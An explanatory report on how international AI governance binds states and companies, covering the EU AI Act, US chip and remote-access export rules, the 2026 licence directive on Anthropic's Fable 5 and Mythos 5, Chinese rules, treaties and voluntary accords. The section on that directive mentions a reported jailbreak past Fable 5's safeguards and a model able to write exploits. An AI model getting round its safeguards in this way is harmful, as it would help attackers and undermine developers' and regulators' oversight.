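# How international AI governance can combine agreements between states with binding rules on particular companies

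## What makes an international regime hierarchical or decentralised?

International AI governance consists of the agreements, institutions and rules that governments use to try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence across borders. Governments make these agreements with one another, but private companies build most of the leading systems. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) illustrates this mismatch with the Global Digital Compact, which United Nations member states adopted in 2024. The states commit to bringing their own digital legislation into line with international law, but they only call on technology companies to respect human rights, without requiring it.

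Proposals for going further range from treaties that leave everything to national law to a world authority that licenses and punishes individual companies. They differ in how many bodies share authority and in whether that authority reaches only governments or also individual companies. People who call a regime "hierarchical" may be referring to either difference, so it helps to distinguish the two.

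### Regimes and regime complexes

*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) defines an international regime, which is broader than a single deal, as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actors' expectations converge" in one area of international relations. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, 2020) applies this definition to AI. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct. Norms are standards of behaviour, in the form of rights and obligations. Rules require or forbid specific acts, and decision-making procedures are the prevailing ways of making and carrying out collective decisions.

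In an imaginary AI regime, the principle might be that a sufficiently capable model can do damage far from where it was trained. The norm might be that each state answers for the developers in its territory. The rule might be that nobody may start a training run above a certain size without a licence, and the procedure might be a yearly vote on that size. Krasner separates these parts because a change in one means something different from a change in another. If the parties vote to double the threshold, they have changed a rule but kept the regime. If they stop accepting that a state answers for its developers, the old regime is gone, even if the threshold formally remains. If they still profess the rules but increasingly depart from them in practice, the regime has weakened.

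Krasner reports that Susan Strange questioned whether the concept of a regime is useful. She held that such arrangements collapse as soon as bargaining power or national interests shift, so the word "regime" obscures the power they depend on. Krasner describes a middle position, which most of his fellow contributors took, that regimes can matter where states acting separately would all end up worse off, but not where each state cares only about its lead over the others. AI probably involves both situations. An accident can harm both of two rivals, whereas a lead in military AI is valuable largely because the other side lacks it.

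Few subjects have just one international regime. Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, define a regime complex as an array of partially overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them, and they stress the lack of hierarchy most. When two rules conflict inside a state, a court, a legislature or an election can usually settle which one prevails. States have no agreed way to settle conflicts between international rules. The UN Charter claims supremacy over other treaties, while the European Union's Court of Justice claims that EU law and human rights obligations override conflicting international law. No third body has the accepted power to choose between these claims.

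The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives climate change as an example of a regime complex, with its framework convention, scientific panel, funds, development banks and city networks. AI governance is developing in the same way. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares fifteen AI instruments and institutions, including the OECD's principles, the Council of Europe's convention, the EU AI Act and the new organisation that China has proposed, and cites an earlier inventory of more than a hundred. Several of the Western-led bodies require members to share certain values, while the Chinese proposal is open to any sovereign state. In such a complex, two bodies could make incompatible demands of a company, with no authority to decide which prevails. So far this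 is mostly a potential problem because, as Chesterman notes, the international responses are overwhelmingly non-binding.

### How many bodies, and how far down

A structure is hierarchical if one body can make decisions that bind states or companies below it. It is decentralised if authority is spread among many states or bodies and none of them can command the rest. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, use the related idea of centralisation, which means having a single authoritative institution at the centre of a regime. Their example is the World Trade Organization (WTO), which they contrast with environmental governance, where parallel institutions overlap. These are matters of degree, and Cihon describes even trade as highly but not entirely centralised. A regime can also have a central institution without being hierarchical if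 that institution has no power to command, such as an organisation that every government has joined but that only hosts meetings and publishes reports.

The simplest decentralised form is the horizontal arrangement, an agreement between states as legal equals, each of which carries it out at home. (Tallberg and colleagues use "horizontal" in another sense, for regulation that covers several policy areas at once.)

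A separate question is whether a regime has authority over companies directly or only through states. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) explain in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* that in the classical theory of international law, states are the subjects, and companies are affected only when a government implements its obligations at home. Many regimes still work that way. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, impose duties on states and supervise how those states regulate private conduct. This authority over companies is indirect because a state must adopt and enforce the rules. Direct authority is the power of an international or supranational body to bind, inspect or penalise a company itself. Kingsbury and colleagues found decisions with direct legal consequences for firms in the Clean Development Mechanism, a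 scheme under the Kyoto climate treaty that certified individual emission-cutting projects.

Crossing the two distinctions gives four combinations.

| | Authority stops at the state | Authority reaches a named company |
|---|---|---|
| **One central body** | World Trade Organization | Clean Development Mechanism |
| **Many bodies, none in command** | Environmental treaties | Private timber certification |

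The last example, certifiers of sustainably harvested timber, is the weakest because, although they deal with producers directly, they are private organisations and a producer can stop working with them. Bank supervision doesn't fit neatly into either category. The Basel Committee brings together the heads of central banks, outside any treaty, to coordinate on matters such as how much capital a bank must hold. Its agreements are not legally binding, but the regulators in such a network enforce the same requirements on banks in their own jurisdictions, and Kingsbury and colleagues judge that the agreements can be highly effective. The distinction between direct and indirect authority matters less when the people who write a rule also apply it.

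*Orchestration*, a study of how international organisations govern, merges the two distinctions. It reserves "hierarchical governance" for governance that is both direct (without intermediaries) and hard (through binding instruments). This definition makes the WTO hard to classify, since it has authority over governments but not companies. Whether rules are binding is better treated as a separate property, because a treaty can be binding yet apply only to states, while the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct is voluntary but addresses the organisations developing advanced AI.

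### One state acting alone

A company can also come under the authority of a foreign government whose rules its own government never accepted. The United States controls exports of advanced chips, and Chesterman takes these controls as proof that the US government can restrict access to the computing power that frontier systems need. The seller must obtain a licence before exporting the chips. The licence can set conditions on who uses them and how, and a foreign buyer who breaks those conditions risks losing future shipments.

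US export controls resemble a regime in which a single body has authority over named firms, but other states have no vote in them, and they can change with an election. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of certain advanced closed models. The next administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, but kept and adapted the controls on chips.

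A state can use its own market in a similar way through conditional market access, which means letting goods, services or inputs cross a border only if the other side meets the agreed standard. International law puts some limits on a state that sets such conditions on its own. Kingsbury and colleagues cite a 1998 ruling in which the WTO's Appellate Body applied both substantive and procedural requirements to an American ban on certain shrimp imports that was aimed at conduct abroad.

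### The companies, the authorities and their instruments

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Regulators usually measure a model's size by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute provider owns or operates large numbers of AI chips and rents out access to them. A chip supplier, such as Nvidia, designs or sells the chips. One company can be all three, as Google is, so a rule has to specify which activity it covers as well as which firm.

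A national regulator gets its powers from one state's law. An international body has only the powers its member states gave it, which may be very limited. Chesterman observes that a few firms in a few jurisdictions control the most important chokepoints in frontier AI. That should make regulation easier for those jurisdictions' governments, but it leaves other governments with little to regulate directly.

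A licence is a permission that a company must hold before it may do something. The issuer can attach conditions to it and can withdraw it. Licences are useful because a company that acts without one has already broken the law, so the regulator need not wait for harm or prove that any occurred.

Three other instruments often appear in the same discussions, and none of them has this effect on its own:

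- A standard is a text that describes adequate practice. It binds a company only once a law, a contract or a licence refers to it. That can happen at some distance: the food-safety standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, for example, gain what Kingsbury and colleagues call a quasi-mandatory effect through a WTO agreement.
- A certificate records an assessor's finding that a product, a firm or a system of management meets a standard. It permits nothing unless some law or buyer insists on it. In jurisdictional certification the finding concerns a state: an international body concludes that the state's system for overseeing its companies meets an agreed standard. The assessors examine the regulator and may never visit a company.
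- A voluntary commitment is a company's own promise. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies agreed with the Biden administration on safeguards that included security testing, as the Carnegie Endowment recounts. A company that breaks such a promise may lose customers or face bad press, but it has no permission to lose.

For a new model, a standard might describe how to test for dangerous cyber capabilities, a certificate might confirm that the developer ran those tests properly, and a licence would allow the release.

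### A developer, a data centre and a provider in three states

Suppose a developer based in state A trains a model in a data centre in state B, on machines rented from a provider based in state C. Under international law, a state may generally regulate what happens on its territory and what its own companies do abroad. It may not send officials to enforce its law in another country without that country's consent.

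State A therefore has the most power over the developer. It can require a licence for large training runs anywhere in the world, demand the company's test results, fine it, and forbid it to release the model in A. It cannot enter the data centre in B, and it can give orders to the provider only if the provider also does business in A.

The building is in State B, so State B's inspectors can enter it and its regulator can order the operator to switch the machines off. But the developer's staff and records may all be in State A, and once training ends the developer can copy the finished model out of State B.

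State C can order its provider to identify its customers, report very large runs and refuse anyone without a licence, even at its sites abroad. If B's law forbids the provider to hand over customer data, it cannot obey both states. C has no direct power over the developer. A fourth government may also be involved, because the chip supplier's home state may have attached conditions to the sale.

Suppose that only A has a licensing rule. The developer could shift the training to a sister company in B that A's law does not cover. If it complied instead, a competitor from state D could still rent the same machines in B and train an equally capable model without a licence. If only B has the rule, the developer can move the run to a data centre in another country. If only C has it, the developer can use a provider from elsewhere or buy its own chips. Some of these workarounds are harder than others,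 because a company can register a subsidiary much faster than it can build a large data centre.

Separate rules in all three states would leave fewer gaps, but one training run might then need three licences with conflicting conditions, with no higher authority to reconcile them. Each regulator would also see only part of the evidence, with A seeing the developer's files, B the hardware, and C the provider's usage records. The three governments would have to agree on whose licence counts and on verification, meaning how each checks that the others are keeping the agreement. A's regulator could take B's inspection reports on trust, send its own inspectors with B's consent, or rely on an international body that has certified B's system of oversight. State D would still be outside the arrangement, and the competitor there could carry on as before unless A, B and C agreed to refuse chips and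 computing capacity to D's unlicensed developers.

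## What binds AI developers and compute providers at the end of 2026?

At the end of 2026, the European Commission, the US Commerce Department and the Cyberspace Administration of China hold the strongest powers over AI companies. Each can order a named company to stop supplying a model, a chip or a service, under its own jurisdiction's legislation rather than a worldwide agreement. Governments have also made agreements with each other about AI, and companies have made promises to governments, but none of these carries a penalty for a company that breaks it.

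### The European Commission's powers over model providers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The provider must document the model, inform the firms that build on it and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider of such a model must also test it adversarially, reduce the risks found, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

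These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. National regulators enforce most of the Act, but the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The Commission can ask a provider for documents and information (Article 91). If the answers are inadequate, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For this it can demand access to the model through an interface or to the source code (Article 92). It can then require the provider to comply or to reduce a risk, and ultimately to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).

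The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A provider can be fined just for withholding information or refusing access. It can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or raise the fine.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once it knows that a model meets or will meet the 10²⁵ threshold, but it doesn't need a licence to release the model. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but Meta is still bound by the legal duties behind the code and has to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

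The EU's 27 member governments used treaties to give a body above them, the European Commission, the power to investigate and fine companies directly. The most the Commission can do to a foreign developer, however, is fine it and cut off its access to the EU market.

### US licences for chips and foreign data centres

American export controls apply to the hardware, including hardware abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it also barred sellers from shipping them to third countries for an entity headquartered in China. The rules on renting remained unclear, but it appeared that Chinese companies could pay to use chips in other countries that they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this practice to the sudden rise of Malaysia,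 Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of AI chips.

BIS addressed the practice in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). Data centres that pool their resources over a network count together towards it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

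A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold equals roughly 750 of these chips, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 750 H100s would take about thirteen months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The rule therefore covers customers much smaller than a frontier developer.

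The obligations continue after the sale. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier must keep records of how the foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership, and must resolve any refusal to answer before proceeding. It must also tell the buyer that switching to the restricted use later will require a licence. A data centre operator in Jakarta that starts renting to a Chinese developer two years after buying the chips must itself apply to BIS. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), operators that already provided such services when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they risk restrictions on future supplies. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

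To enforce the rule in Jakarta, BIS depends on the supplier's records and the operator's need for more chips. The rule also puts pressure on governments. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. The Commerce Department has also warned that it may take measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

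It is uncertain whether existing law supports the rule. BIS used to advise companies that selling computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, and it supported a bill to change that, the Remote Access Security Act, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered these services. On that reading, operators who thought they were within the law had been breaking it for up to three years. BIS did not draft the text alone. Its announcement (BIS, 2026) attributed the writing to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as evidence of a split inside the government.

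In the same rule, BIS formally rescinded most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights. US export law now has a general licensing rule for renting out chips but no dedicated category for models trained on them.

### The licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Five months earlier the Commerce Department had used export law directly against a model developer, Anthropic. The company's Mythos 5 model can find unknown software vulnerabilities and write code that exploits them. Anthropic released a version called Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against such work. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the episode to an Amazon researcher who reported a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the report to the administration.

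On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before supplying either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. US export law can treat releasing technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the requirement also covered foreign users in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Fortune (2026) reported. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

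Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. The company argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that account, and the department declined to give its own.

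The company's technical staff met department officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent another letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners" and for the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained under the requirement until 30 June, when the department removed the controls on both models. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

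The episode shows how much one state can do alone when a developer is in its territory. The US government got a commercial model withdrawn worldwide within hours by sending a single letter, without a treaty or a new statute. Users abroad lost the service although their governments had no part in the decision. The Commerce Department would have had far less power over an equally capable model from a developer in Paris or Hangzhou.

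The law firm Mayer Brown examines the directive's legal basis in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). Lutnick relied on a statutory power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' offensive capabilities give this concern a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for extending it to every foreigner in every country. The department had also never treated access over the internet as an export, and its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 took the opposite view of cloud software. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

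Export controls are also poorly suited to this kind of product. As Reddie observes, they regulate goods, software and technical information that cross a border, whereas the weights of a frontier model stay in the United States and customers abroad use it through the cloud. A nationality test is workable for deciding which engineers may see a blueprint, but it led to a total shutdown when it was applied at a few hours' notice to a service with, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of users.

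The department had also published no criteria for granting a licence, so Anthropic could not look up how well a model must resist jailbreaks. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the company later called for a consistent way to assess and fix jailbreaks. In its June statement, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute sets a fair and technically grounded procedure. In the department's defence, such a procedure would probably have been slower, and officials believed that people could already misuse the model. Mayer Brown notes that the department used the tools it had and could still publish more precise technical thresholds later.

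### Is Executive Order 14409 a licensing system?

On 2 June, ten days before the first letter, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI innovation and security. It created a voluntary mechanism for developers to work with the government on the release of frontier models, but whether a developer can really decline is disputed.

OpenAI's conduct suggests that a developer can't decline the government's requests, or at least that declining looks risky. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI previewed its next generation of models to the government. At the government's request, it then released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.6. No law compelled OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two newest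 models for two weeks. Lutnick's language also points towards licensing. In a post quoted by Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

A developer that ignores a voluntary mechanism has not broken the law. To stop the developer, the Commerce Department would have to send another letter and perhaps defend that letter in court. OpenAI called its staged release a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process" for future models. Until that process exists, developers have no stated conditions to meet and no formal permission to rely on.

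The order is probably best understood as a voluntary review backed by the threat of an export directive. That threat depends on the department's claim that using a model over the internet counts as an export. If a court rejected the claim, developers could refuse the review at much less risk. The Legion LegalTech case raised the question of the department's authority, but the court may have little left to decide now that the controls have been lifted.

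### China's registration system and US state laws

China's rules for services aimed at the public come closer to a standing licence. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. In practice, companies do this before launch, and regulators treat registration as approval.

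A technical standard describes the assessment, for which the company compiles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, ranging from subversion of state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules and have a non-compliant foreign service blocked.

The system mainly regulates what a model generates for the Chinese public. The measures do not cover a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to that public. A developer could therefore train a model with dangerous capabilities and use it internally, or sell it only abroad, without going through this assessment.

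Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027.

### What governments have agreed with one another

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first AI treaty designed to be legally binding. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. States that join must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must apply the treaty's obligations directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state may choose "other appropriate measures" instead. The treaty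 does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A conference of the parties reviews states' reports but cannot fine anyone, so the treaty would affect a developer only through national law.

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025 that have no regulatory powers. One is a scientific panel of forty experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly report that must not prescribe policy. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other participants. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. These bodies may help governments agree on the facts, but neither can require a company to disclose information.

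The United States and China have a more limited arrangement. After a summit at the White House in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI, or "super intelligence" as the Trump administration calls it, and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what a warning would contain. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a spokesman for China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue but said the United Nations should have the central role in global AI governance.

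The White House promised a meeting by November. Early that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that he expected to advance the talks in Shenzhen. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described them as forthcoming.

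Trump and Xi did meet on that trip. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. As reported in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, he mentioned neither a formal session of the dialogue nor a threshold for alerts. It is therefore unclear whether the promised round took place. The only reported result is an understanding between the two leaders, as described by the American side. It goes further than the November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but neither has an enforcement mechanism.

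Even the incident channel depends on rules for companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on which ones to pass on. Otherwise, a government might not know about an incident it should report. His example of a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the two rivals can go much beyond the limited results of the September summit, although he thinks talks could build some confidence.

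### Voluntary commitments

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, but it has no legal force, so an auditor who found a serious failing could not invoke any penalty under it.

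A week earlier, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had asked for much more. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, headed the list. Other signatories came from Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore, which has also proposed a UN convention. According to *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026), the signatories want mandatory testing before release, with outside experts who have enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

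The Stubb-Støre call creates no obligations, even for the governments behind it. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, did not sign, and neither did the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. The signatories could still make testing a condition of selling in their markets, as the EU already does for models with systemic risk.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, together with ten companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. They promised outside testing and mechanisms for shutting models down. Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign,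 and neither did China, Google or Meta.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the accord, and Microsoft signed only the Call. A company can therefore choose the text that suits it or, like many developers, sign neither.

The French safety group CeSIA criticizes the Paris Call as weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, so each company decides for itself when a model is dangerous enough to shut down. Like the White House accord, it also has no sanctions. Such promises can still have legal consequences, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about its practices. But the agency would be enforcing consumer law, and it could not take a model off the market simply because an auditor found it unsafe.

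The table sets out who agreed to each arrangement, whom it binds and who can punish a breach.

| Arrangement | Who agreed to it | Whom it binds | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | EU member states and the European Parliament | Providers that place models on the EU market | European Commission, by fines, restriction or recall |
| US rule on chips and remote access | US government alone | Chip suppliers, and data centres anywhere that hold the covered chips | Commerce Department and US courts; loss of future chip supplies |
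| Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (12–30 June 2026) | US government alone | Anthropic | Commerce Department and US courts |
| Executive Order 14409 | US president alone | No company; participation is voluntary | Nobody under the order, though an export directive could follow |
| China's generative AI measures | Chinese government alone | Providers of services to the public in China | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities, by suspension or blocking |
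| California and New York laws (New York's from January 2027) | State legislatures and governors | The largest frontier developers | State attorneys general, through civil penalties |
| Council of Europe convention | Signatory states | States that ratify it, once it is in force | Nobody at international level |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly | Nobody | Nobody |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | The two governments, politically | Nobody |
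| White House accord | Trump and six companies | The six companies, voluntarily | Nobody under the accord |
| Stubb-Støre call | Leaders and ministers from 21 countries, and the European Commission | Nobody | Nobody |
| Paris Call | Six states and ten companies | The signatories, voluntarily | Nobody under the call |

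## How can an agreement between states bind a company?

A treaty binds the states that accept it, so a further legal act is needed to bind a company. National legislatures usually do this. Within the European Union, the EU's institutions can do it too, and the UN Security Council can name a company and order every member state to freeze that company's money. The choice of body affects who can grant or refuse permission, who can punish the company and where the company can appeal.

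### Treaties that require states to license companies

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 (the United Nations' *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*) deals with private companies in one sentence of Article VI. Their activities in space require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". A government must therefore approve a private mission in advance and monitor it throughout. The treaty leaves the rest to national law. It names no regulator, sets no penalty and does not define which state is "appropriate" when a company from one country launches from another.

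One American case shows how national law fills these gaps. In January 2018 the start-up Swarm Technologies put four satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket, although the US Federal Communications Commission had refused permission because they might be too small to track. The company later paid $900,000 to settle the case. The commission's power to refuse and the size of the payment both came from US law. Swarm could have contested a penalty only in the United States, because the treaty gives companies no international court or appeal body.

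The Outer Space Treaty gives governments a strong reason to supervise their companies. Article VI makes each state internationally responsible for its "national activities" in space, whether an agency or a company carries them out. Under Article VII, a state that launches an object, pays for the launch or provides the territory or facility is liable for damage to other parties. Careful supervision does not excuse a state under either article. An AI treaty modelled on these articles would hold a government responsible for harm its developers caused even if its regulator had done everything right, and many governments would probably refuse to sign it.

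The *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961*, as amended in 1972, regulates companies in much more detail. States must license drug manufacturers and the premises they use. A licensed manufacturer also needs a periodic permit that specifies which drugs it may make and how much of each. Traders need licences too, and companies must keep records for at least two years of what they make, buy and sell. State enterprises need no licence, as *Manufacture and Importation of Drugs* notes, although states must still control the quantities these enterprises hold. The same exemption in an AI treaty would free government laboratories from licensing.

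The convention's rules on trade make governments check one another. Suppose that a company wants to ship morphine from one country to another through a third:

1. The buyer obtains an import certificate from its own government.
2. The seller shows this certificate to its government, which may then authorise the export, provided that the shipment stays within the importing country's estimated needs.
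3. One copy of the export authorisation travels with the drugs and another goes to the importing government.
4. The transit country must detain the drugs if they arrive without that document.
5. The importing government sends the authorisation back, marked with the amount that arrived.

If paired documents show that 50 kilograms left and only 40 arrived, the exporting government can see the difference without sending inspectors abroad. Such documents would suit AI chips, which have to be physically shipped. They would work less well for model weights, because a developer can copy a file abroad without going through customs.

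National authorities issue all these licences and punish companies that break the rules. The convention requires each state, subject to its constitution, to make intentional violations criminal offences and to punish serious ones adequately, particularly by imprisonment. A manufacturer that loses its licence appeals under national law. If a government fails to run the system, it answers to the other parties to the convention.

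### When a treaty needs a national statute

Courts in some countries can directly apply certain treaty provisions, which lawyers call "self-executing". Dutch courts do this when a provision is clear enough to bind everyone, and they give it priority over a conflicting statute. In the United Kingdom, a treaty doesn't change anyone's domestic rights or duties until Parliament legislates. Courts in the United States ask whether the particular treaty was meant to take effect without further legislation.

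The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, ruled that the United States must reconsider the cases of about fifty Mexican prisoners whom police had not told of their right to consular help. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court accepted that this ruling created an international obligation but held that American courts could not enforce it without legislation from Congress. Congress passed none, and Texas executed José Medellín, one of the prisoners, that August.

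A duty to license companies will nearly always need a statute, even in the Netherlands, because a judge can apply a clear prohibition but can hardly set up a regulator, write an application procedure or set the maximum fine. Criminal penalties need an especially clear basis in law, since a company must be able to know in advance what counts as an offence.

If the legislature does nothing after ratification, the state breaches the agreement, but the company has broken no law and cannot be charged. Under treaty law, the government cannot use its domestic law, or its parliament's failure to change it, to justify the breach to other states. A later statute would normally apply only to later conduct. Some governments avoid this problem by passing the statute before they ratify, which causes delay. Others may stretch an older law to cover the new subject, as the US Commerce Department did when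 it used export controls against Anthropic's models. The company can then challenge both the order and the government's legal authority to issue it.

### What a state must do to avoid blame

Outside special regimes such as space law, a state is responsible for its own failures, not for everything its companies do. Those failures include not taking reasonable care to prevent companies under its control from causing serious harm elsewhere. This duty of care is known as due diligence, and a state can meet it even if harm occurs.

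The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) applies this duty to greenhouse gases. A state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit private emissions, according to a passage quoted in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*. HSF Kramer's *Defining state obligations in a warming world* explains that the wrongful act is the state's breach of its obligation, not the emission itself. So a government that diligently regulates a power company may not be in breach even though the company emits carbon dioxide, while a government that does nothing can be.

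A government may incur legal responsibility by issuing a licence. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) lists granting fossil fuel exploration licences among the conduct that may form part of a state's wrongful act. By analogy, an AI regulator that approved a dangerous model without examining it might worsen its state's legal position, because the approval would prove that officials knew about the project.

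A state can establish a breach without showing that it caused particular damage, but must show causation to obtain reparation. The court rejected the argument that climate change is too diffuse for anyone to prove causation, but it also refused to presume causation. Slaughter and May's *ICJ advisory opinion on states climate related obligations* reports that each injured state can, in principle, act separately against each state responsible.

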